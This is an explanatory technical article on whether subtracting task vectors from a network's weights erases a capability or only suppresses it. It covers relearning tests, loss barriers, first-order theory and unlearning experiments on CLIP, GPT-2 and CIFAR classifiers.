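# Does Subtracting Weight Directions Remove a Capability from a Neural Network or Only Suppress It?

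## Task vectors, subtraction and what removal would mean

Fine-tuning a neural network changes its weights, and subtracting that change can make the network worse at a chosen task. The evidence so far suggests that subtraction usually suppresses the capability rather than removing it, so a little further training can bring it back. The result is guaranteed only when subtraction exactly undoes a known fine-tune, which restores the earlier model and whatever it could already do. Few researchers have run the decisive test of further training on subtracted models, so part of the evidence comes from other editing methods.

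Each unit in a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The weights store what the network has learned, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Fine-tuning is further training, usually short and on a narrower dataset, that starts from the weights produced by a much larger earlier run called pretraining. Every possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, with the loss as the height at each point. Fine-tuning moves the model from one point to another.

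Here, a capability is what a model can do on a task, including anything it regains after brief fine-tuning. A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out a particular computation. Circuits are hard to find in large models, so a toy example helps. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that learn to recognise logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Some first-layer units have large positive weights from exactly those four variables and push the output towards yes. Other units counteract false positives. Together they form a circuit that a person can read directly from the weights.

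### Task vectors and negation

The term "task vector" comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write θ_0 for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights after it. The task vector is the difference, weight by weight:

τ = θ_ft − θ_0

If fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.40 to 0.46, the entry of τ for that weight is 0.06. Negation subtracts a scaled copy of the vector from a model's weights. Applied to the starting model, it gives

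θ_new = θ_0 − λτ

where λ sets the size of the step. With λ = 1 the weight in the example goes to 0.34. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying values on held-out data, and found that negation lowered scores on the chosen tasks with little loss elsewhere.

In machine unlearning, the wider effort to make trained models forget, the forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which performance should be preserved. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, define the retain set strictly, as all the training data outside the forget set. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. When Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, tried to make an image model forget a dataset of cars, they used ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, as the retain set to represent everything else the model should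 still recognise.

### Two operations under one name

People use "subtracting a task vector" for two quite different things.

One use of subtraction is to undo a known fine-tune. Since τ = θ_ft − θ_0, subtracting τ from the fine-tuned weights θ_ft gives back the original weights θ_0, up to rounding. This amounts to reloading the original checkpoint, so no influence of the fine-tuning data remains.

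Subtracting the full task vector also removes everything else the model learned in the same run. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) therefore taught each model the facts to be forgotten and the facts to be kept in a single run. Otherwise, a return to the starting weights would have counted as perfect forgetting with nothing else lost. The guarantee also requires subtracting the very same vector. In one variant, Yang and Yeung trained a separate copy on the forget facts alone and subtracted a multiple of its task vector from the jointly trained model. The terms then no longer cancel, so the arithmetic doesn't guarantee where the model ends up.

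Even returning exactly to θ_0 may not remove a capability, because a model can score badly on a task and still hold most of what the task needs. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that fine-tuned image models reuse features from pretraining. If a fine-tune mostly connected existing features to a new set of answers, undoing it removes the connection but leaves the features. The data's influence is gone, but a few training steps may be enough to bring the capability back, as they may have been to produce it in the first place.

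The other operation is meant to weaken something the base model could already do, so it goes past the starting point, to θ_0 − λτ. Ilharco and colleagues used it in their main experiments. Their largest version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, averaged 64.8% on eight image tasks before any fine-tuning on them, so reloading θ_0 would not have weakened those abilities. Instead, they fine-tuned the model to be better at a task, then moved the weights from θ_0 in the opposite direction to the change that fine-tuning had made.

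Subtracting a task vector is meant to remove a capability by reversing the weight change that strengthened it, but it moves the weights to a point that no training run has reached. Because the loss is a curved function of the weights, if raising a weight from 0.40 to 0.46 strengthened a circuit, lowering it to 0.34 need not dismantle that circuit. It may only weaken the circuit's signal relative to others, or disturb a neighbouring computation that uses the same weight.

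### Erasure, suppression and general damage

If a model fails on the forget set after subtraction, the edit may have erased the capability, suppressed it, or caused general damage. After erasure, the model relearns the task no faster than a model that never learned it, whereas after suppression it relearns the task much faster. General damage means the edit broke computations that many tasks share, so the forget score fell along with everything else.

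General damage is the easiest of these to spot. Ilharco and colleagues compared negation with gradient ascent, which reverses training to raise the loss on the forget data. On the language model GPT-2 Large, gradient ascent cut the share of toxic outputs to 0.0%, but only because the model could no longer write coherent text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to more than 10 billion. Testing on a retain set reveals damage this severe immediately, but it can miss milder damage to tasks that nobody thought to include.

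You can't tell from a good retain score or a low forget score whether an edit erased a capability or only suppressed it, because both scores depend only on the network's final output. An edit can spoil that output at the last step and leave every earlier step intact. Yang and Yeung deliberately built such a case using logits, the raw scores a language model gives each possible next word before it turns them into probabilities. They subtracted 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers and changed nothing else. This cuts the odds of a forgotten answer against any other word by a factor of about 22,000, so the model practically never produces it, but everything that computes the answer stays in place. In 12 of 45 trials, the edited model still passed all their output-based checks.

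Very low scores can be evidence against erasure. Guessing on a four-choice test earns 25% on average. A model that scores 5% is selecting the right answers far less often than chance, which it could not do reliably unless its weights still encoded information about which answers are right.

### The relearning test

The usual test is to train the edited model again for a short time and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Recovery alone is weak evidence that the capability was only suppressed, because any competent model improves when it trains on a task, even one it never knew before. The test therefore also needs a retrained reference, which is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Both models get the same further training, with the same data and number of steps, and the tester plots a relearning curve for each.

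In an invented example, two edited models both score 25% on a four-choice test, the level expected from guessing. After 50 steps of fine-tuning, model A is back at 70% and model B has reached 30%. A retrained reference also starts at 25% and reaches 31%. Editing only suppressed the capability in model A but appears to have erased it in model B, provided model B's retain scores are sound. A badly damaged model can also relearn slowly because it has nothing to build on. If the reference had instead reached 68%, that would show the task is easy to learn, and model A's quick recovery would no longer be evidence that any of the capability had remained after editing.

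Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, put the comparison into a formula, which they apply to models that store networks of linked facts. With S for the score on the forget set, it reads

excess recovery = [S_edited(after) − S_edited(before)] − [S_reference(after) − S_reference(before)]

In the first version of the example, model A's excess is 45 − 6 = 39 points and model B's is 5 − 6 = −1. Fazel and colleagues need the second bracket because a model that never saw a deleted fact can partly work it out from related facts. The formula is less reliable when the two models start from different scores. A model that climbs from 5% to 25% has gained 20 points but is still only guessing, which is a reason to look at the whole curves.

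The choice of reference also matters, because an edited network could relearn faster than a freshly initialised one even if the capability had been removed. Neyshabur and colleagues scrambled the pixels of their images so that no visual feature from pretraining could help, and networks with pretrained weights still learned faster than networks with random ones. Some of the speed of relearning therefore comes from being a well-trained network of any kind. The reference must share that advantage and differ only in never having been trained on the forget set. *Unmerge* (2026) accordingly uses a model retrained from the same starting weights on the retain set alone as the target for a fine-tuned model.

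A true reference for a model edited by θ_0 − λτ is hard to build. The capability came from pretraining, so building one means repeating the pretraining without the relevant data, and it is not obvious which data those would be for a skill as diffuse as reading digits. Even where retraining is feasible, one reference is only one sample. Yang and Yeung rebuilt theirs several times with nothing deliberately changed, and the loss moved by more than 0.93 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) for a tenth of the facts. Gaps smaller than that between an edited model and its reference may be noise.

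Testers also have to decide what to fine-tune on. Training on the forget set gives the old capability its best chance to return, but it also teaches the model the answers. The Alignment Forum post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* describes a test that avoids this problem. Testers take independent facts that should all have been removed, fine-tune the model on some of them, and check whether accuracy rises on the others. If it does, the fine-tuning cannot have supplied those answers. Kodama and colleagues also fine-tune on unrelated material only, so any return of the target capability must draw on what the edit left behind.

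Some researchers report the score after a fixed number of steps, as in the example above. Others report relearn time, the number of steps or passes through the data that a model needs to reach a fixed score. Kodama and colleagues measure the time until a network again detects 80% of the cases it should. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the Anamnesis Index, which divides the edited model's relearn time by that of the retrained reference. A value near 1 suggests erasure, and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains.

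### Barriers and basins

Relearning is a movement through weight space, so another line of research looks at the ground between the edited model and the original. Take two models, θ_a and θ_b, and blend their weights, with a fraction s from the first and 1 − s from the second. As s runs from 0 to 1, the blend travels along the straight line between them. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on that line rises above what the two models' own losses would predict. In the form that Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, use, with L for the loss,

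B(θ_a, θ_b) = max over s from 0 to 1 of { L(sθ_a + (1 − s)θ_b) − [sL(θ_a) + (1 − s)L(θ_b)] }

If the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly connected, which is called linear mode connectivity. The threshold for "close to zero" is a convention. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured error instead of loss and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

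Frankle and colleagues also subtracted the plain average of the losses at the two end points, whereas the formula above subtracts a weighted average that shifts along the path. The choice hardly matters when the two models are equally good, but it matters a lot on the forget set, where an edited model and its original are not. Suppose the original has a loss of 0.5 on the forget set, the edited model has a loss of 4.5, and the loss rises at a constant rate from one to the other. The plain average is 2.5, so the older definition gives a barrier of 2.0 even though the path has no hump. The formula above gives a barrier of zero.

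A basin is a region of weight space in which low-loss models are connected by paths without loss barriers. Neyshabur and colleagues require these paths to be straight, because earlier work had found winding low-loss paths between practically any two trained networks, so allowing curved paths would put every good model in the same basin. Their formal definition also requires the loss to be nearly constant inside the region and higher just outside it.

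For negation, the points on the straight line between θ_0 and θ_0 − λτ are the models that smaller values of λ would have produced. If the loss on the forget set falls steadily along that line toward θ_0, fine-tuning could recover the old capability by following it, though it may take another path. A loss barrier on the line is limited evidence of erasure because fine-tuning can go around it. Between independently trained networks, a barrier may exist only because the same hidden units are in a different order.

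## What the mathematics says about subtraction

Calculus predicts how subtracting a small enough vector from a model's weights will change each of the model's outputs. Several papers use this prediction to explain why subtracting a task vector can reduce performance on one task and spare others. Their results apply directly to subtraction, but they cover only loss or accuracy immediately after the edit. Any conclusion about relearning is a further inference from the same algebra.

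### The first-order expansion

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ. The gradient ∇f(x; θ_0) lists how fast that output changes as each weight increases. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of τ and adding the products gives ∇f·τ, the rate at which the output changes along τ. For negation, the prediction is

f(x; θ_0 − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) − λ∇f(x; θ_0)·τ

In a network with two weights, the first-order expansion is accurate when λ is small but not when it is large. The network computes y = abx, where a connects the input to a single hidden unit and b connects that unit to the output. At (a, b) = (1, 1), an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Suppose that fine-tuning to raise this output to 1.44 moves the weights to (1.2, 1.2), so τ = (0.2, 0.2). At the starting point ∇f = (1, 1), so ∇f·τ = 0.4. For λ = 0.5, the expansion predicts an output of 0.8, and subtracting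 λτ changes the weights to (0.9, 0.9), which give 0.81. For λ = 4, the expansion predicts −0.6, but the weights become (0.2, 0.2), which give 0.04.

The exact output is 1 − 0.4λ + 0.04λ². The expansion omits the last term, which comes from the curvature of the function. Because this term depends on λ², it grows faster than the linear one as the step gets larger, and it has the same sign whether τ is added or subtracted. Adding τ once raises the output by 0.44, while subtracting it once lowers the output by only 0.36. When a function is curved, reversing the sign of the weight change therefore reverses only part of fine-tuning's effect on the output.

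The expansion holds when λτ is small enough that curvature doesn't matter. It becomes exact for infinitely wide networks, in which training barely moves any single weight. Some researchers suspected that large pretrained models also stay in this linear regime during fine-tuning, and that this was why adding and subtracting task vectors worked.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether fine-tuning CLIP stays in the linear regime by applying ordinary task vectors to the network's first-order expansion instead of the network itself. The two should perform alike in that regime, but the expansion did clearly worse on single tasks. When they added the vectors for eight tasks together, ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, averaged 71.4% accuracy and its expansion 57.1%. Fine-tuning CLIP evidently relies on curvature too, so the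 first-order formula is only a rough guide to what subtraction does in CLIP.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a different condition for task arithmetic, which they call weight disentanglement. Take several tasks that have no inputs in common, and add their task vectors to θ_0 with coefficients α_1, α_2 and so on. The network is weight disentangled over some range of coefficients if

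f(x; θ_0 + α_1τ_1 + α_2τ_2 + …) = f(x; θ_0 + α_tτ_t) when x belongs to task t, and f(x; θ_0) when x belongs to none of the tasks.

Each task's direction then changes the function only on that task's inputs. Negation uses a single vector with coefficient −λ, so subtracting a vector for recognising cars would change the network's answers only on pictures of cars.

Disentanglement allows the effect on the car pictures to be nonlinear. A vector whose subtraction left car recognition unchanged would also satisfy the condition. Disentanglement can therefore explain why retain scores stay high after negation, but not why forget scores fall or whether they will stay low.

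Real networks meet the condition only approximately. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took pairs of tasks and counted how often each task's vector changed the predictions on the other task's inputs. In CLIP, this error was small near θ_0 and grew once both coefficients passed 1. Networks fine-tuned from random weights showed no useful separation. ViT-B/32 trained this way averaged 48.5% on single tasks, but adding the eight vectors together gave 5.5%, about the score of the untrained network. The separation that makes clean subtraction possible thus comes from pretraining.

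Linearised fine-tuning makes subtraction more effective by replacing the network with its first-order expansion around θ_0 and training that, so the expansion no longer has to approximate the original network. Everything learned is then in the term that changes sign with λ, so subtraction reverses all of it. Side effects on other inputs grow in proportion to λ, without the λ² term, which allows a larger step before performance on the retain set suffers. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted as much as they could while keeping 95% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. Average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 48.4% to 10.9% with linearised fine-tuning and to 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

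Linearity alone doesn't prevent interference. In a linearised network, subtracting the vector of task A changes the output on an input x_B from task B by −λτ_A·∇f(x_B; θ_0). This change is zero only if the dot product of τ_A and the gradient is zero. In *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) added a penalty on that product during fine-tuning, which needs inputs from the other tasks but no labels. Their best negation took the target tasks down to 6.7% under the same 95% rule. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) pursues the same goal without data from the other tasks.

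Yoshida and colleagues also point out that negation has no natural stopping point. Without interference, the ideal λ would be infinite, because increasing λ would keep moving the output on the forget set in the unwanted direction. No value of λ marks the point where the capability is gone. In practice, damage to performance on the retain set limits how large λ can be.

When a linearised network trains on squared error, each component of the error shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. These factors depend on the gradients ∇f(x; θ_0), which don't change as the weights move. Subtraction therefore increases the initial error but doesn't change the rate of relearning, which is a drawback for anyone who wants erasure.

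The two-weight network is an extreme example. Its linearised version computes a + b − 1 for an input of 1. Subtracting 4τ changes the output from 1 to −0.6, and one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 returns both weights to 1. One step is also enough to restore them after a subtraction of 50τ.

If pretraining has made a model's gradients well suited to a task, linearised negation leaves that advantage in place. A reference model that had never been trained on the task would probably lack it, so the edit likely suppresses the capability rather than removing it. Subtraction could erase such a capability only through the network's curvature, which also makes the edit less predictable and, in CLIP, less selective.

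### Subtraction as gradient ascent

Gradient descent builds up a task vector from many small steps, each against the gradient of the loss at the current weights. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, work out the simplest case, in which every step uses the full training set. One epoch, or pass through the data, is then one step. With learning rate η and loss L, a one-epoch task vector is

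τ = −η∇L(θ_0)

Substituting τ = −η∇L(θ_0) into the negation formula gives θ_0 − λτ = θ_0 + λη∇L(θ_0), which is one step of gradient ascent with step size λη. If the base model is already at a minimum of the task's loss, the gradient is zero and fine-tuning produces no vector to subtract. This is why the toy example needed a fine-tuning target of 1.44 rather than 1.

After several epochs, τ is −η times the sum of the gradients at all the points that training passed through. The main theorem in *On Task Vectors and Gradients* concerns adding such vectors, and shows that their sum matches joint training on all the tasks after one epoch. After more epochs, the two differ by an amount of order η², which depends on the curvature of the losses. This difference may be small early on. In tests on image tasks, the gradients of the first five epochs all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of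 the first, where 1 means the same direction. Ordinary fine-tuning uses small random batches and often an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, but the proof covers neither random batches nor such optimisers.

Negation and gradient ascent give different results over longer runs because negation reuses the gradients from fine-tuning, which shrink as fine-tuning nears a minimum. Gradient ascent recomputes the gradient at every step, and it tends to grow as the loss climbs.

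Subtracting a fine-tuning vector can raise the loss much less than running gradient ascent for the same number of steps. Consider a model with one weight and a quadratic loss whose minimum is zero, where each step of descent covers 10% of the remaining distance to the minimum. Twenty steps cover 88% of the original distance. Subtracting the resulting vector from the starting weight moves it that far in the opposite direction and raises the loss to 3.5 times its starting value. Twenty steps of gradient ascent from the same start, each lengthening the distance by 10%, raise the loss to 45 times its starting value. This fits what Ilharco and colleagues saw in GPT-2 Large, where gradient ascent destroyed the model's ability to write but subtraction did not.

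The link with gradients also suggests how fine-tuning might reverse subtraction. If the gradient is about the same at the edited weights as at θ_0, each epoch of the original fine-tuning moves the model by about one τ, so roughly λ epochs would return it to θ_0. If the loss surface is bowl-shaped in this region, the gradient is larger at the edited weights, and so are the first steps back. Relearning is slow only if the edit reaches weights where the gradient on the forget set is small although the loss is high. The formula for negation contains no term that moves the model towards such weights.

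### What the negation theorems bound

In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about subtraction in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which is not linearised. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Attention sets how much each token, or piece of the input, contributes to the result.

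Each task in the theorem is a yes-or-no question with its own pattern, μ. An input contains copies of μ and its opposite, −μ, along with irrelevant tokens, and the right answer depends on which of the two patterns is more common. Fine-tuning uses stochastic gradient descent and the hinge loss, which falls to zero once the model's output favors the right answer by a set margin. The theorem also assumes large batches, enough training steps and many hidden units.

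The edited model is θ_0 + τ_1 − λτ_2, where task 1 is the one to keep and task 2 the one to forget. (The paper writes the subtraction as addition with a negative coefficient.) Let r = μ_1·μ_2 measure how similar the two patterns are, from −1 for opposites to 1 for identical ones. Unlearning succeeds if the loss on task 2 stays above a fixed constant and the loss on task 1 exceeds its small fine-tuned value by at most a term proportional to the size of λ. The conditions depend on r:

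- For irrelevant tasks, with r = 0, any λ of zero or more succeeds, although a very large λ weakens the guarantee for task 1.
- For contradictory tasks, with r below 0, subtraction succeeds up to a limit of order 1/r². The paper gives the smallest sufficient step in three inconsistent forms.
- For aligned tasks, with r above 0, the theorem guarantees success only if r is not too close to 1, and then only for leaving τ_2 out or adding a little of it. It offers no guarantee for subtracting it, since task 1 relies on part of the same pattern.

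Under the theorem, λ = 0, which subtracts nothing, counts as successful unlearning of an irrelevant task because the proof starts from weights close to zero. That base model can do neither task, and adding τ_1 teaches it only the first, so there is no knowledge of task 2 to remove. In practice, negation usually targets something the base model can already do, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

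A model in this setting solves a task if its attention concentrates on the relevant pattern and a fair share of its hidden units respond to μ or −μ. To prove that the model has unlearned task 2, Li and colleagues need to show only that one of these conditions fails. The loss can therefore be high while the other condition still holds, and fine-tuning would have to restore only the one that failed.

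Their experiment with coloured digits shows that high loss on a task doesn't mean the capability has been erased. An image model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and colour strongly predicted the answer, but in opposite directions in the two contradictory tasks. Subtracting the second task's vector at λ = 1 left accuracy at 94.2% on the first task and 5.0% on the second. An accuracy of 5.0% is so far below chance that the edited model must still separate odd from even almost perfectly, even though the result is excellent by the theorem's standard. With irrelevant tasks, accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to 50.3%, which is chance level and doesn't show whether the model can still separate the digits. With aligned tasks, the best choice was to subtract nothing.

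Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, bound the damage to other tasks without assuming a particular architecture. They assume that fine-tuning on each task has converged, so that the gradient there is zero, and that no task vector has a squared length above C. They also assume that near its fine-tuned weights the loss of the control task curves by at most K, and that λ is no greater than 1. If ρ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two task vectors, then for every control task

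L_control(θ_0 − λτ) − L_control(θ_0) ≤ KC(3/2 + ρ)

The proof measures distances from θ_0 + τ_control, the weights that fine-tuning on the control task would reach. The gradient of the control loss is zero there, so moving away raises that loss by at most K/2 times the squared distance. The edited model differs from this point by λτ + τ_control. The squared length of this difference is at most 2C(1 + ρ), so it contributes KC(1 + ρ) to the bound. Comparing θ_0 with the same point adds at most KC/2.

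For two versions of CLIP, Zeng and colleagues measured task vectors with lengths between 1.79 and 3.18, so C is about 10 and the bound is at least 15K. The guarantee therefore allows a large rise in loss unless the loss surface is very flat, with K well below 0.1. In their tests, negation did much better than this worst case, while gradient ascent cut ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy to 0.3%.

The bound does not cover performance on the task being forgotten, and an edit with λ = 0 satisfies it. Li and colleagues bound the forget loss, but only at the moment of the edit. Neither theorem limits how quickly fine-tuning brings the task back. The discussion of models that resist relearning covers a separate theorem on that question, which involves the variance of a model's internal representations.

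### Relearning in a network with two weights

The two-weight network is small enough that we can follow every step of relearning. The task is to output 1 when the input is 1, with loss ½(ab − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.5. Each step of gradient descent adds 0.5(1 − ab)b to a and 0.5(1 − ab)a to b, using the old values of both.

Subtracting 4τ from (1, 1) makes this network fail, giving weights of (0.2, 0.2) and an output of 0.04. Setting only the output weight to zero also makes it fail, giving (1, 0) and an output of 0. For comparison, a network that has never learned the task might start from small weights such as (0.1, 0.1), with an output of 0.01. The table gives the outputs of all three networks as they train.

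| Training steps | After subtracting 4τ, from (0.2, 0.2) | After cutting the output weight, from (1, 0) | Never trained, from (0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.088 | 0.500 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.844 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.992 | 0.108 |
| 6 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The network with the cut output weight starts with the lowest score but passes 0.99 after three steps. The network that went through subtraction takes six steps, and the untrained network takes eight. Networks that fail almost equally right after an edit can therefore relearn at very different speeds.

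The speeds differ because the edits leave different weights. For small steps, the output rises by about 0.5(1 − ab)(a² + b²) per step. At (1, 0), the first weight is intact, so a² + b² = 1 and the gradient rebuilds the missing weight immediately. At (0.2, 0.2), a² + b² is 0.08, and each weight grows slowly until the other is larger. Subtraction did more lasting damage here because it weakened the whole path from input to output, which was possible only because the function is curved. In the linearised version, the same subtraction took one step to reverse.

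Whether six steps count as erasure depends on which network the subtracted one is compared with. It is slightly faster than the untrained network at (0.1, 0.1), but it would be exactly as fast as one that happened to start at (0.2, 0.2), because plain gradient descent depends only on the current weights and not on how they got there.

With λ = 5, subtraction moves the weights to exactly (0, 0). Both parts of the gradient are zero there, so plain gradient descent can't restore the capability from that point. But if the weights shift even slightly, to (0.001, 0.001), gradient descent brings the output to 0.99 in 20 steps. Increasing λ to 10 moves the weights to (−1, −1), where the output is 1 again without any training.

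A real network is unlikely to reach such a point, because λτ would have to match a circuit's weights entry by entry to cancel it. In the toy network, τ is 20% of each weight, so it points in the same direction as the weights. The vectors that Zeng and colleagues measured in CLIP were 0.33% to 0.65% as long as the full set of pretrained weights. Even if one of them pointed in exactly the same direction as those weights, λ would have to be at least 150 to bring them to zero. With λ near 1, most of the network's weights barely change, though the change may be larger in the few that matter most for a task.

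## Straight-line paths between the original and the edited model

An edit that barely changes most of the weights may leave the model in its original loss basin, where it can easily recover the capability. Researchers can check for this by measuring the loss along the straight line between the original and edited models. In experiments on small image classifiers, these measurements gave some indication of which edited models would relearn. They can't establish whether a capability is gone, because there can be no loss barrier between a network that never learned a task and one that did, and there can be a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. The experiments tested other editing methods, so they provide only indirect evidence about subtracting weight directions.

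### Shared basins and shared mechanisms

Frankle and colleagues looked for the point in training at which a network's final basin is determined. They trained an image classifier for a number of steps, copied it, and finished training both copies on the same images in different random orders. If they copied the network at the very start, error on the straight line between the finished networks rose to the level of random guessing in every network but the smallest. Error no longer rose this way when they made the copies a little later, after 3% of the training run for ResNet-20, a small classifier, and about 20% for ResNet-50, a larger one trained on ImageNet.

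A pretrained model is well past that point, so we might expect two fine-tunes of it to stay in the same basin even though they train on new data. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of ResNet-50 models on photographs, clip art, quick sketches or chest X-rays, and found no barrier between two models that started from the same pretrained weights. Networks trained from random weights had barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of picture also shared a basin, and blends of them often did better than either one.

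The rule holds less strictly for language models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tunes of one pretrained language model can fall into a few basins rather than one, and that models in the same basin tend to generalise similarly to unfamiliar examples.

A shared basin would be strong evidence about erasure if it meant that two models work in the same way. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied whether it does, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a small box to some of the training images, whose position indicated the class, and the networks learned to rely on this shortcut. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes.

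Fine-tuning left the shortcut in place. When 60% of the original training images had boxes, a fine-tuned network scored 75.7% on pictures without one, so it could use the picture itself. But its score fell to 23.6% when the box was in a random position, and when the box and the picture indicated different answers, it gave the box's answer 83.4% of the time. In a related experiment, networks fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates usually stayed linearly connected to their parents and kept using the box. Networks fine-tuned at a large learning rate were separated from their parents by a barrier and ignored the box.

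Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two good models are not linearly connected, even after reordering their units, they rely on different features of the input. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks. They also state that models with different mechanisms may still be linearly connected.

The conjecture also assumes that both models do well on the data used for the comparison. An edited model fails on the forget set by design, so the conjecture can apply only to the retain set. A barrier on the retain set would suggest that the edit changed how the model does the tasks it was supposed to keep, but it would provide little evidence about whether the targeted capability was removed or only suppressed.

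### Where subtraction puts the model

The starting, fine-tuned and edited models all lie on the line θ_0 + cτ, at c = 0, c = 1 and c = −λ respectively. Work on fine-tuning and shared basins mostly concerns blends of trained models. Negation moves the weights from θ_0 away from the fine-tuned model, outside the range that such work covers.

The basin may end soon in that direction. Neyshabur and colleagues extended the line between two fine-tuned models by its own length at each end and found that both models were close to the edge of their basin. Their line doesn't pass through the pretrained weights, so this is only weak evidence about negation.

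When researchers choose λ by the 95% rule for ImageNet accuracy, the edited model still has a fairly low loss on the retain set. Unless accuracy dips and recovers at some smaller λ, the loss is also fairly low at every point between θ_0 and the edited model, so the two models are linearly connected on the retain set, or close to it.

The loss on the forget set is supposed to rise. If it rises slowly at first and then steeply, the curve stays below the straight line between its end points, so the formula given earlier gives a barrier of zero. If it rises steeply and then levels off, the formula gives a positive barrier even though the curve has no hump. The second shape is more encouraging for erasure because relearning starts slowly on a plateau. Anyone who tunes λ on held-out data can draw both curves with almost no extra work.

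### Recovery from the retain set alone

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough comparison of edited models with their originals. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The model is small enough to retrain, so they had a retrained model to use as a reference.

They chose the 500 least typical of the 5,000 airplane images as their forget set. A network will still classify an ordinary airplane photograph correctly without having trained on it, so forgetting and relearning such images can't be distinguished from generalisation. On the atypical images, the retrained reference scored just under 50%, so accuracy well above that must come from having trained on those particular images.

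Siddiqui and colleagues compared ten existing editing methods with three they proposed or adapted. After each edit, they fine-tuned the model for 10 epochs on the retain set, in some runs adding 10 or 100 of the forgotten images, and measured accuracy on forgotten images they had held back.

With several methods, accuracy on the forget set was near 50% after the edit and rose to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. The retrained reference stayed near 50% after the same fine-tuning, so excess recovery, as defined earlier, was about 50 points. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten images, so the edit must have left the information in the weights, which makes this one of the clearest demonstrations of suppression for any editing method.

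The content of the fine-tuning data still mattered. Siddiqui and colleagues repeated the test on a model edited with SCRUB, an existing method, replacing the retain set with test images the model had never trained on. Forget accuracy recovered less, particularly when they added few or none of the forgotten images. Data the model has already trained on seems to be unusually effective at moving it back towards its old state, so a relearning test on unfamiliar data may miss recovery that would occur with the retain set.

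The pattern held when the forget set was 1% of the dataset, drawn from all ten classes, and also on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Even TAR, a method designed to make language models resist fine-tuning, added no resistance when the researchers applied it on top of other edits.

The study's comparison doesn't include task-vector negation, and neither do the appendices to the original preprint. The most similar method in the study is NegGrad+, which alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. Both edits are related to gradient ascent, but negation has no step that repairs performance on the retain set. Forget accuracy came back in a longer test of three methods, including NegGrad+, with 300 epochs of fine-tuning on the retain set. This suggests, without testing it, that forget accuracy could also come back after negation.

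### Distance and barriers as predictors

To find out why some edits held better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues measured each edited model's L2 distance from the original (the square root of the summed squares of all the weight changes) and the accuracy of blends along the straight line between the two models. They blended both the weights and the running averages that these networks use to rescale signals between layers, because mismatched averages alone can make a blend fail.

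The table sets the distances beside the relearning results on CIFAR-10 for the methods that they discuss in most detail.

| Method | How it edits the model | Distance from the original | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Pushes outputs on the forget set away from the original model's, and matches them on the retain set | Small | Very weak |
| Circuit Breakers | Does much the same to internal representations | Small | Very weak |
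| Random Relabeling | Trains on the forgotten images with random labels | Small | Very weak |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | Fine-tunes on the retain set while shrinking the weights | Larger | Some |
| L1 Sparse | Does the same with a penalty that favours zero weights | Larger | Some |
| Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning | Raises the loss halfway between the original and the edited model | Fairly small | Weaker than the two methods below |
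| Weight Distortion | Adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set | Among the largest | Strong |
| Weight Dist Reg | Rewards distance from the original while fine-tuning on the retain set | Among the largest | Strong |

The interpolation curves at first showed a similar pattern. SCRUB left the edited model linearly connected to the original. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse, which resisted relearning somewhat better, produced models separated from the original by a barrier. Retraining from scratch also produced a barrier, even though the retrained model started from the same random weights as the original. This fits what Frankle and colleagues found about networks that diverge at the start of training.

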